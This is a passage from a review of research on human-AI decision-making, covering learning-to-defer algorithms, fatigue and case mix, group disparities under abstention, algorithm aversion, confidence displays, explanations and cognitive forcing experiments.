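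The hospital's forecast was wrong because it assumed that a person's accuracy on a case does not depend on which cases the model defers, or on the fact that it defers them. This fixed-human assumption is explicit in the theory. Madras and colleagues treat the decision-maker as a "fixed, unknown black-box", and Mozannar and colleagues model the person as "a fixed predictor". The best rule also depends on this assumption, because deriving it requires that the choice about one case not change the terms for any other.

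Retrospective simulations cannot test the assumption because they build it in. They use labels that people gave before any model sorted the cases. A researcher applies a deferral rule, looks up the stored labels for the deferred cases, and counts the errors. An image therefore has the same label whichever rule selects it. Such a simulation can show whether the deferred images are harder than average, since the old labels contain more errors on hard images, but not whether a radiologist reads an image differently when she knows that the model deferred it or when she has seen only difficult images all morning.

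Most of the evidence for learning to defer comes from simulations of this kind. Mozannar and colleagues compared methods on seven datasets, five with recorded human labels and two with artificial experts. Madras and colleagues simulated their decision-makers and explained that data on real decisions are hard to obtain.

Deferral can also change the mix of cases that people see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred 10% of all images (a coverage of 90%), they deferred between 38% and 48% of those showing a collapsed lung. If 32 of every 1,000 new patients have a collapsed lung, 12 to 15 of the 100 deferred images would show one, about four to five times the usual rate. Pesenti and colleagues say that the theory commonly assumes human performance to be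 "independent of the deferral policy", but in their experiment with 226 people, a very uneven mix of deferred images lowered accuracy.

### Algorithms that let human accuracy vary

Three papers from 2026 relax the assumption in different ways. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) lets a person's accuracy change over time. It cites a workshop where 197 radiologists read mammograms and correctly called 83% of healthy women healthy in the early morning, but only 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues replace *e*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) with an error rate that also depends on the time *t*. A neural network estimates this rate from the usual course of a session and from the person's recent results, which the system can observe only on deferred cases.

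Mou and colleagues tested the method on photographs from CIFAR-10, with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. Accuracy was 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points higher than with a rule that ignored time. When they replayed the 200 answers that each annotator had actually given, the gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest could have been due to chance. In a test on chest X-rays, they exaggerated the simulated radiologist's decline to make differences between methods easier to see.

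The replay used answers from real people who had labelled every image they received, without any deferral system, so the system's choices couldn't have affected their answers. In these tests, a person's accuracy varied with time but did not depend on the deferral policy. Mou and colleagues write that they have not validated the method with real clinicians or moderators.

In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) assume that every deferral tires the person, so the person's accuracy depends on the deferral policy. Suppose, for example, that 100 images arrive in the morning and 100 in the afternoon. The model is right on 85% of the morning images and 60% of the afternoon ones. The radiologist is right on 90% of the first 100 images she reads in a day and 70% of any after that. A rule that compares accuracy case by case defers the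 morning images, because 90% is more than 85%, and then the afternoon images, because 70% is more than 60%. The team gets 90 + 70 = 160 images right. If the model keeps the morning images and defers only the afternoon ones, the team gets 85 + 90 = 175 right.

The best choice on each case now depends on its later effects, so Zhang and colleagues use reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error to choose actions with good long-term results. They also set limits on how many cases the person receives. In their model, the person's accuracy rises during a warm-up period and then falls along an S-shaped curve. In one version, it starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and declines towards 50%. By the time the person has handled half the cases in the session, accuracy has dropped to 72.5%.

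Zhang and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier methods at the same coverage. However, they simulated the human answers with the same kind of formula that the algorithm was designed to exploit. In the simulation, a tired person picks a wrong label at random and is no more likely to err on a hard image than on an easy one. The results show that planning ahead helps if people tire in this way, but they provide no evidence that people actually tire like this.

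What a person sees on the screen may also affect her answer. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses, for each case, whether to consult a person, what to show her (for instance, a raised or lowered confidence score) and how to combine her answer with the model's. In this framework, how likely she is to give each answer depends on the display.

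To learn these probabilities, the system needs records in which people saw different displays. A hospital that has always shown its radiologists the same screen has no data on how they would respond to another one. The amount of data Gao and colleagues need for their guarantee grows with the inverse square of the rarest option's probability, so an option ten times rarer could require 100 times as much data.

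For their main test, Gao and colleagues fitted a simulator to a dataset of over 30,000 recorded interactions between people and a model. On a sarcasm-detection task, with no penalty for consulting a person, their best policy reached 80.6% accuracy, compared with 79.2% for the best alternative. On an art-classification task, it reached 77.8%, compared with 77.7% for never consulting anyone. Another test used records of radiologists who had worked with a model. These records are more informative than older labels made without a model's help, because they include people's responses to a prediction. But the method assumes that a person's answer depends only on the current case and how it is displayed, so it cannot represent a radiologist who reads differently because most of the images she now sees are ones the model failed on.

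### Abstention and differences between groups

A deferral rule can raise average accuracy and still leave some patients worse off. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied models that had learned misleading shortcuts. One model had to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

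Abstention may not help these patients, because the model's wrong predictions about them can have high confidence. Suppose the model is right about 60 of 100 such patients, and that 30 of the right predictions and 30 of the 40 wrong ones have high confidence. If the model decides every case, its accuracy is 60%. If it abstains whenever its confidence is low, it decides 60 cases and gets 30 of them wrong, so its accuracy on the cases it decides falls to 50%. Those 30 patients with wrong predictions never reach a radiologist.

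Jones and colleagues examined five datasets of images and text. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models abstained more often, but accuracy on the worst-served group did not always rise. It fell on a dataset of portraits, where the model had to identify hair colour and had learned to associate it with gender. On three others, including the X-rays, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On the fifth, where the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, every group gained, but unequally. When the model abstained on half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst.

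One remedy is to reduce the differences in accuracy between groups before adding abstention. In tests, training models to perform well on whichever group had the highest loss made accuracy similar across groups when the models decided every case. Abstention then improved accuracy for every group. This training requires knowing which group each training case belongs to, and hospitals do not always record that.

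Jones and colleagues measured accuracy only on the cases that the model kept. A patient's outcome also depends on who decides the deferred cases and how well. Madras and colleagues had already argued that if a doctor is biased against a group, a less biased model should defer fewer of that group's cases. They added a term to the loss that penalizes differences between groups in the system's final error rates. Mozannar and colleagues later made equality a strict requirement. Their exact search can look for the most accurate combination of model and deferral rule that gives two groups the same overall error rate on the training data.

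Both methods calculate the person's part of the error rate from recorded or simulated labels, so the equality they achieve also depends on the fixed-human assumption. Suppose a system defers 5% of men's cases and 30% of women's, and overall accuracy calculated from the old labels is equal for both groups. If radiologists are 10 percentage points less accurate on deferred cases than they were in the old labels, overall accuracy will be 0.5 points lower than calculated for men and 3 points lower for women.

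## Laboratory experiments: what leads people to follow or reject a prediction

Unlike the ideal worker of decision theory, real people don't know how reliable they and the model are. They have to guess from cues, such as a mistake they saw the model make, a confidence score on the screen, or how sure they feel. Laboratory experiments vary these cues and usually assign participants to the versions at random, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance must come from the cue.

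### Errors that people have seen

In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They read the applications of real former students and forecast how well each had done, as a percentile of the class. A statistical model built from the same data also made forecasts. One group first made 15 practice forecasts and learned how far off they were. A second group saw 15 of the model's forecasts and its errors, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all of the next ten students.

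In the paid round, the model's forecasts were off by 22 percentiles on average, and people's were off by 27. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts chose the model less often than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.0 in the control group and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. People who had seen only their own errors rated their confidence in their own forecasts at 2.5 on average, compared with 2.7 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Dietvorst and colleagues use the term "algorithm aversion" for the avoidance of a superior algorithm. They attribute it to people losing confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person after the same mistake.

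They repeated the experiment online with 410 and then 1,036 people, who ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. People's errors on this task were nearly twice the model's, and seeing the model's forecasts still made people less likely to choose it. (In the smaller experiment, the effect could have been chance among those who had seen the model win.)

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people gave advice more weight when they were told it came from an algorithm. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, showed them an estimate of 163 pounds, and let them revise their guess. The true weight was 164. Some participants read that the estimate came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm took the average. The weight of advice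 was 0.45 when the estimate was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to people, so somebody who first guessed 143 pounds would have moved to 152 in the algorithm group and 149 in the other. The algorithm also had more influence than people when participants forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how much one stranger would like another (0.38 against 0.26). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of that last experiment, the researchers on average expected the algorithm to have less influence than people.

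The two sets of experiments agree about people who have no experience of the algorithm, which resolves much of the conflict between their findings. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. Neither had the people in Dietvorst and colleagues' control conditions, who, as Logg and colleagues point out, chose the model more often than the human forecaster.

The experiments also differed in the alternative to the algorithm. Most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants compared the model with themselves, while Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm's advice with other people's. People tend to discount any advice in favour of their own view. When Logg and colleagues gave 403 people the airline task without any practice, the preference for the algorithm was weaker if the alternative was the participant's own forecast than if it was a stranger's. But attachment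 to one's own judgment can't fully explain algorithm aversion, because seeing the model err still put people off it in another of Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, where the alternative was a stranger's forecasts.

The measures also differed. A person who gives advice a weight of 0.45 takes it seriously, but she might still pick her own forecasts if she had to choose one source for all ten students. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports from three later experiments that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

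The effect of seeing a model's errors matters for deferral because the workflow determines which errors a worker sees. If a model handles the easy images without showing them to a radiologist, she may see few of its successes.

### People's own confidence and the model's

People's confidence in their own forecasts can change how much they rely on a model, even when their opinion of the model stays the same. In one experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, all 206 participants practised on the admissions task and saw both their own errors and the model's. One group earned a dollar for each forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, another had to come within 5 percentiles, and the third earned more the smaller their average error. People in the 20-percentile group were more confident in their own forecasts than people in the other two groups (3.2 against 2.7) and about as confident in the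 model. They chose the model less often than both other groups, though the difference from the 5-percentile group was just short of statistical significance. The 20-percentile target was easier for the model too, so it gave people no reason to prefer their own forecasts.

A model can also display its confidence. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, tested whether this helps, using three classifiers based on VGG-19, an older image-recognition network. Classifier A was less accurate than people, B was about as accurate, and C was more accurate. Each of 135 online participants worked with one classifier and labelled 192 distorted photographs. They gave a first answer, saw the classifier's output, gave a final answer and then learned the correct label. About half saw the 16 possible labels shaded in darker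 or lighter green according to the classifier's confidence. The others saw only its top label.

Showing confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with classifier C, lowered them by 23% with A, and made no clear difference with B. These effects are small. Someone who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would be right about 82% of the time with C and about 75% with A.

The display also raised the odds that people switched from their first answer by 56% with A, the weakest classifier, and by 41% with B, but lowered them by 30% with C, the strongest. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that C's scores helped confident participants to ignore C when it was unsure. A's scores may have misled people because they matched its accuracy least well. But A was also the least accurate classifier, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of calibration and accuracy. The two screens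 also differed in more than confidence. Only one showed the classifier's second and third choices, and some people may have switched to one of those.

The participants' own confidence mattered here too. The surer they were of their first answer, the less likely they were to change it.

### Learning from feedback

Showing a badly calibrated score would do less harm if people learned to correct for it. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether they do, using 200 online participants and a simulated AI. In each of 50 rounds, a participant watched coloured dots for one second, saw the AI's prediction of the more common colour with a confidence score, judged whether the prediction was right, and immediately got feedback. The two colours were equally common, so watching the dots didn't help, and participants could do well only by learning what the scores meant.

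The AI was right half the time in all four versions of the experiment. An ideal observer using the scores would have correctly judged whether the AI was right or wrong for 97% of its predictions.

| AI's confidence | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first 10 rounds | Participants' accuracy, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
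| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence about as well as they learned the standard scores. Those with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong predictions in the first ten rounds and 19% in the last ten. Reversed scores were much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers counted participants as non-learners if their accuracy over the last 20 rounds was 60% or lower. Non-learners made up 44% of the people with reversed scores and fewer than 15% in each of the other versions.

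To explain the difference, Li and Steyvers assume that a participant translates the displayed confidence *c* into a belief *v*, the probability that the prediction is right:

log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* · log(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

Here *b* is baseline trust and *w* is sensitivity to the score. A person with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes every score at face value. The average participant started with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69, so they treated a score of 50% as if it were 65%, and a score of 10% as if it were 29%.

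After each round, the participant compares *v* with the outcome *g*, which is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. The surprise, *g* − *v*, changes both numbers:

*b* changes by α<sub>b</sub>(*g* − *v*), and *w* changes by α<sub>w</sub>(*g* − *v*) · log(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

The learning rates α<sub>b</sub> and α<sub>w</sub> can differ between right and wrong predictions. Suppose the overconfident AI gives a score of 90% to a prediction that turns out to be wrong. The average participant had believed that prediction 89% likely to be right. With the learning rates Li and Steyvers estimated for this case (α<sub>b</sub> = 0.46 and α<sub>w</sub> = 0.05), *b* falls to 0.19 and *w* to 0.59. The next score of 90% counts as 82%, and a score of 50% as 55%. By the end of the experiment, *b* had fallen to −1.9 and *w* had risen to almost 3, so a score of 50% counted as only about 13%.

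A lower *b* corrects for overconfidence, but using a reversed score requires a negative *w*. People who learned to do this ended with an average *w* of −2.15. The non-learners ended close to zero, which means they had stopped using the score without discovering that it was reversed.

A model's confidence scores can be reversed for a particular group of patients. In the earlier hypothetical example of patients without a chest tube, the model was right on half of its high-confidence predictions and on three-quarters of the others. A radiologist would find this reversal harder to learn than the participants did, because these patients would be mixed in with others for whom higher confidence did mean higher accuracy.

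Li and Steyvers' participants also had an unusually easy signal and got feedback within seconds. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues' participants got feedback on all 192 photographs, but the display still made them less accurate with classifier A. They had to weigh the score against their own reading of the photograph, which Li and Steyvers' participants could not do. Having to weigh the two may make learning harder, though the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

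### Choosing before seeing the answer

In the admissions experiments, people had to choose between the model and themselves before they saw the forecasts that counted. Gor and colleagues ran a quiz competition, with one tournament in person and one online, in which the same 23 experienced players made both this kind of decision and decisions about answers they could already see. The 16 AI teammates used language models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

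On some questions, an AI teammate could answer on its own as soon as it was confident. A correct answer earned 10 points. A wrong answer barred the whole team from answering that question again and lost the team 5 points if it came before the end of the question. Between questions, a team could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game. Players did not know what it would answer next, so they had to rely on its record and the topic. Recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of muting. Teams also muted AI teammates up to 30% more on topics such as music, where the AI teammates were weaker.

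Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points per game than they would have without muting. Those eight got 79% of the gain available to a team with perfect foresight. The estimate is rough, since nobody can know whether a player would have answered if the AI had stayed silent. Teams made 73% of their muting decisions too late and 18% too early, and the early ones came almost ten questions too soon on average. The ninth team, a strong one, muted too readily and missed points that its AI teammates could have earned.

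Abandoning a machine after seeing its errors hurt people's performance in the admissions experiments but mostly helped in the quiz. This may be because the machines differed in how accurate they were compared with people. The admissions model predicted better than the people who rejected it, while the AI teammates got 29% of their self-initiated answers wrong, compared with 20% for the players. Muting an AI teammate is therefore evidence of a bias against algorithms only if the AI would have done better.

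On the remaining questions, the players answered both before and after seeing their AI teammates' answers. Their first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82% of the time, while a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59% of the time. This is complementary performance, though the organisers had encouraged it by commissioning questions that exploited the weaknesses of both people and AI systems.

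One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted why teams revised their answers. In 55% of cases, the reason was that the AI teammates agreed with each other, and in 35% it was the players' own knowledge. Confidence scores, which were a poor guide when people and AI disagreed, were the reason in only 2% of cases. Agreement was more reliable, but when both AI teammates gave the same wrong answer, teams gave up a correct first answer more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall. When the AI teammates disagreed, teams got better with practice at picking the right one, and their success rate rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds.

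### Paid participants and professionals

Laboratory experiments are a good way to find out whether a cue can change how much people rely on a model. Researchers can recruit enough people to compare several versions, since payments can be small. Li and Steyvers paid participants $1.25, plus one cent for each correct judgment, for about nine minutes' work, and Tejeda Lemus and colleagues paid $7 for judging 192 photographs. Researchers can also control everything that participants know about the model. In 7 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the researchers simulated the model, so they could decide when it would be wrong.

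The size of an effect in a laboratory experiment may not carry over to a hospital. A radiologist has years of training and may have to answer for her mistakes. She often learns the truth about a patient months later or never, so she has much less chance to correct for a misleading score than a participant who gets 50 answers in nine minutes.

It is hard to say even whether professionals will follow predictions more or less readily than other people. Logg and colleagues compared 301 lay people with 70 national security professionals who regularly make forecasts. The professionals gave less weight to an algorithm's advice, which made their estimates less accurate. If other experts do the same, online experiments overstate how readily experts follow predictions. But the quiz players were also experts, and they adopted an AI answer 96% of the time when they had no answer of their own or were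 unsure of the one they had. The national security professionals may have been more confident in their first estimates than the quiz players were in theirs.

### Whether the combination beats the better party

Single experiments don't show whether people usually use these cues well enough for complementary performance. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which predate current language models. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each comparison as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average performances divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

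On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64). But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less than the AI alone. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong.

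Random overrides also reduce accuracy more when the model is more accurate. With two possible labels, overriding a random fifth of the predictions lowers accuracy from 90% to 74%, but only from 60% to 56%.

The type of task also mattered. Combinations showed a performance loss when people chose between fixed options, such as whether an image shows cancer (*g* = −0.27). They appeared to show a gain when people created something, such as a text or a picture (*g* = 0.19), although that gain on its own could have been due to chance. Neither displaying the AI's confidence nor providing explanations made a significant difference on average. But an average near zero can result from effects in opposite directions, like the benefit with classifier C and the harm with classifier A.

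Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated the 2024 analysis for generative AI. They used AI agents to search for papers and extract the results, and checked only small samples of the agents' work themselves. The sample is almost entirely new and covers 420 papers, including many on creative tasks. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without outliers. Online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, whereas the 2024 analysis found no clear difference between types of participant. Results were also better when people and AI divided the work, for example by taking different subtasks. That is encouraging for deferral, but deferral divides cases rather than subtasks, and these comparisons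 between studies do not establish causes.

The 2024 result may also reflect how little chance participants had to learn when to overrule the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind that result. The typical study gave people 30 cases in a single session, with no practice or feedback, and only 10 papers included conditions in which participants found out the right answers. In conditions with such feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), and in conditions without it, they did slightly worse (*g* = −0.17). Neither figure differs clearly from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them is weak, though stronger among experiments that also gave explanations. None of the papers assigned feedback at random, so the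 experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways.

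## Laboratory experiments: whether explanations and enforced reflection help

A confidence score shows how sure a model is, but it gives the worker nothing to check against the case. An explanation might, for example by showing a radiologist that the model based its score on an old scar. Experimenters have tested whether explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones, and whether people use explanations better when something makes them stop and think.

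### What an explanation can reveal

Engineers usually explain an opaque model after the fact, with a separate method that analyses its predictions. That method is often a machine-learning system too, so the worker has to rely on one to explain another, as Theunissen and Browning (2022) point out in *Putting explainable AI in context*.

The most familiar explanations highlight the words in a text, or the regions of an image, that most influenced the prediction. Highlights can expose a model that relies on something irrelevant, such as a chest tube in an X-ray. But if the model relies on the right region and still labels it wrongly, the highlights don't reveal the error.

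A system can also show training cases that resemble the new one or that influenced its prediction. The radiologist may notice an important difference between these cases and her image. But if the method matched the images on brightness, the cases may have little to do with the disease.

Written reasons are arguments for the predicted label, in ordinary sentences that anyone can read. But both people and language models can write a plausible argument for a wrong answer.

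By Bayes' rule, an explanation helps a worker judge whether a prediction is right only if it tends to differ between right and wrong predictions. Suppose a model's "cancer" labels are right 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1, and its highlights fall on a suspicious patch in 90% of the right predictions and 45% of the wrong ones. When a radiologist sees highlights on the patch, the odds double to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. When they fall elsewhere, the odds are multiplied by 0.10/0.55, the probability drops to 42%, and she should reject the label. If the highlights fell on the patch equally often in right and wrong predictions, they would not help her tell the two apart, however reassuring she found them.

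### Explanations that made people agree more

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared showing people explanations with showing them only the model's prediction and confidence. Online participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each version had about 100 participants. The researchers chose items on which the model was about as accurate as people, so that each had a chance to correct the other.

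On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's prediction and confidence were right 89% of the time, which is complementary performance. People who also saw the most influential words highlighted were right 88% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations made no clear difference to overall accuracy on the book reviews or the LSAT questions either.

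On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation of the predicted answer were more likely to agree with the model, whether it was right or wrong, than people who saw only its prediction and confidence. They therefore did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong, which left the average unchanged. This is understandable on the LSAT questions, where the explanations were short written arguments. One of the researchers wrote the arguments for wrong answers in the same tone and at the same length as those for right answers, so participants could not tell them apart by style.

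On the book reviews, by contrast, highlights raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model's mistakes on these reviews were easy to spot, since most people working alone got the same reviews right. Participants who had seen a few obvious mistakes may have stopped accepting the model's predictions without checking them.

The researchers also tried a display that highlighted evidence for both labels whenever the model's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with its low-confidence predictions but were no more accurate overall. On each set of reviews, 18 of the 25 low-confidence predictions were right, so doubting them all equally would have led people to reject more right predictions than wrong ones. When a researcher picked the highlights by hand, 53% of participants on the beer reviews found the explanations useful, compared with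 38% for the automatic ones, but accuracy did not clearly improve.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

People may accept a wrong prediction because checking it takes about as much work as doing the task themselves. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* by asking online participants to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right on 80% of the mazes. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

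With no explanation, people followed more wrong suggestions in mazes of 25 × 25 squares than in 10 × 10 mazes. Showing the path as a coloured line made no clear difference at either size, but it reduced overreliance in 50 × 50 mazes, where solving the maze unaided was hard and following the line was still easy. Another group got the path as directions ("left, up, right" and so on), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They followed wrong suggestions about as often as people with no explanation. In a small extra test, the path turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants followed a wrong suggestion.

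Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by costs and benefits. A person weighs the effort of checking against what she stands to gain from a right answer. In a simplified form, which assumes that checking always leads to the right answer, she checks when

*qB* > *C*,

where *q* is the probability that the prediction is wrong, *B* is what a right answer is worth to her and *C* is the cost of checking. In one experiment, participants earned a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right. With an AI that was wrong on 20% of mazes, checking was worth 0.2 cents on average for the small bonus and 10 cents for the large one. People relied on wrong suggestions less when the bonus was larger.

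An explanation that is easy to check lowers *C*. The formula also implies that people will check less as models improve, because a smaller *q* reduces the benefit of checking. With a bonus of 50 cents and an AI that is right 99% of the time, checking is worth only half a cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not vary the AI's accuracy, so they did not test whether people check less as it improves.

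The researchers measured how much participants valued an explanation by having them choose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation as well for fewer credits. Participants were willing to give up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one. In medium mazes, they were willing to give up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions.

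This account can reconcile the maze results with those of Bansal and colleagues. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the reviews were so easy to judge that explanations saved little effort, and that the LSAT explanations were too complicated to help people much in checking the answer. But they proposed this after those results were known, and they did not measure the effort in those tasks. They had predicted that the path would reduce overreliance in the medium mazes, and it did not. A stronger test would measure how long checking takes with and without an explanation, and use that to predict where people will overrely.

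Highlights on a mammogram are also harder to check than a path through a maze, which anyone can follow to see whether it reaches the exit. The highlights save a radiologist some searching, but she still has to judge whether the highlighted patch is cancer. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative AI conversations, cites an experiment that compared complete and partial solutions. Both reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more. That fits the idea that people benefit most when they can check the whole answer.

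### Source evidence and written reasons

A designer can give people the material behind a prediction instead of explaining the model. Warren and colleagues did this in their fact-checking experiment with 208 online participants. Each person assessed eight claims, half of which a language model had judged wrongly, and could open two documents that the model had used. One group also read the model's reasons for its verdict, and another read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. The third group saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

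Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The written explanations made no clear difference to either figure. Participants used 39% of the wrong verdicts in the group given reasons, 32% in the group given explanations of certainty, and 36% in the group given neither. Unlike the LSAT arguments, these explanations pointed to particular passages, and participants could check whether a passage supported the conclusion. Some said they had caught errors in the model's logic that way.

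The explanations did reduce how much people read. Only 55% to 57% of the people with a written explanation opened both documents for every claim, compared with 83% of those without one. Reading less did not clearly make them worse at rejecting wrong verdicts, so the explanation may have been a reasonable shortcut for many of them. This shortcut would be riskier in a workplace where explanations leave out inconvenient passages.

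Putting the documents on the same screen may have mattered too. In earlier experiments that Warren and colleagues cite, people had to follow links to outside sources, and at most 28% did so. But all three groups could open the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the documents reduced overreliance. The researchers had also removed the sources' names and told participants to treat the sources as reasonably reliable, so participants did not have to judge reliability themselves, which is a large part of a fact-checker's job.

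### Making people think before they follow

Cognitive forcing interrupts quick judgement at the moment of decision so that a person thinks the case through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation and extends it to AI-assisted writing. Examples from those two fields include checklists and the diagnostic time-out, a deliberate pause before a doctor settles on a diagnosis.

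Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms of enforced reflection with 199 online participants. People looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. It also suggested replacements and estimated their carbohydrate savings and similarity in flavour. To encourage reflection, the study had participants give their own answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or see it only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and some had no AI.

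| Measure | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance from 64% to 48% but left overall accuracy almost unchanged, and well below the AI's own 75%. The averages imply that when the AI was right, about 67% of people in the forcing designs found the right ingredient, compared with about 72% of those who saw the explanation immediately. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so this small loss on the right suggestions nearly cancelled a larger gain on the wrong ones. With a more accurate model, forcing would lower overall accuracy at the same rates.

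There were no significant differences between the three forcing designs, but some take more time to use. A 30-second wait on each of 40 images would add 20 minutes to a radiologist's work, while a button would add almost nothing. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate display (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). The more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they did when the AI was wrong, so a hospital that chose its software by user satisfaction might choose badly.

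Buçinca and colleagues also compared participants by need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys mental effort. Among people high in this trait, forcing reduced overreliance from 77% to 57%. Among the others, it fell from 50% to 37%, which could have been chance. They worry that forcing widens the gap between the two groups, since the people who enjoy effort already did better on the task, but the evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, both groups got clearly better at finding the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 percentage points, but only the high group clearly improved at getting both the ingredient and its replacement right.

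The benefit does not extend to every task. *AI Watchdog* reports an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people low in need for cognition. Forcing makes people spend time on a case, but that may not help if they have no good way to judge it, as when they must predict violence from a case file rather than identify rice in a photograph of a meal.

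Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked people for an answer before showing them the prediction, which is one of Buçinca and colleagues' designs for forcing reflection. These experiments may therefore underestimate overreliance in workplaces where workers see the prediction from the start.

The table also suggests why a hospital might withhold doubtful predictions instead of explaining them. On meals where the AI was wrong, people who never saw a suggestion did much better than people in the forcing designs (49% against 27%). The people without suggestions did much worse on the other meals, so withholding helps only if the system can identify the predictions likely to be wrong. These participants had no AI on any meal, so their results do not show how people decide a case that a model has deferred.

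### Whether reliance requires understanding

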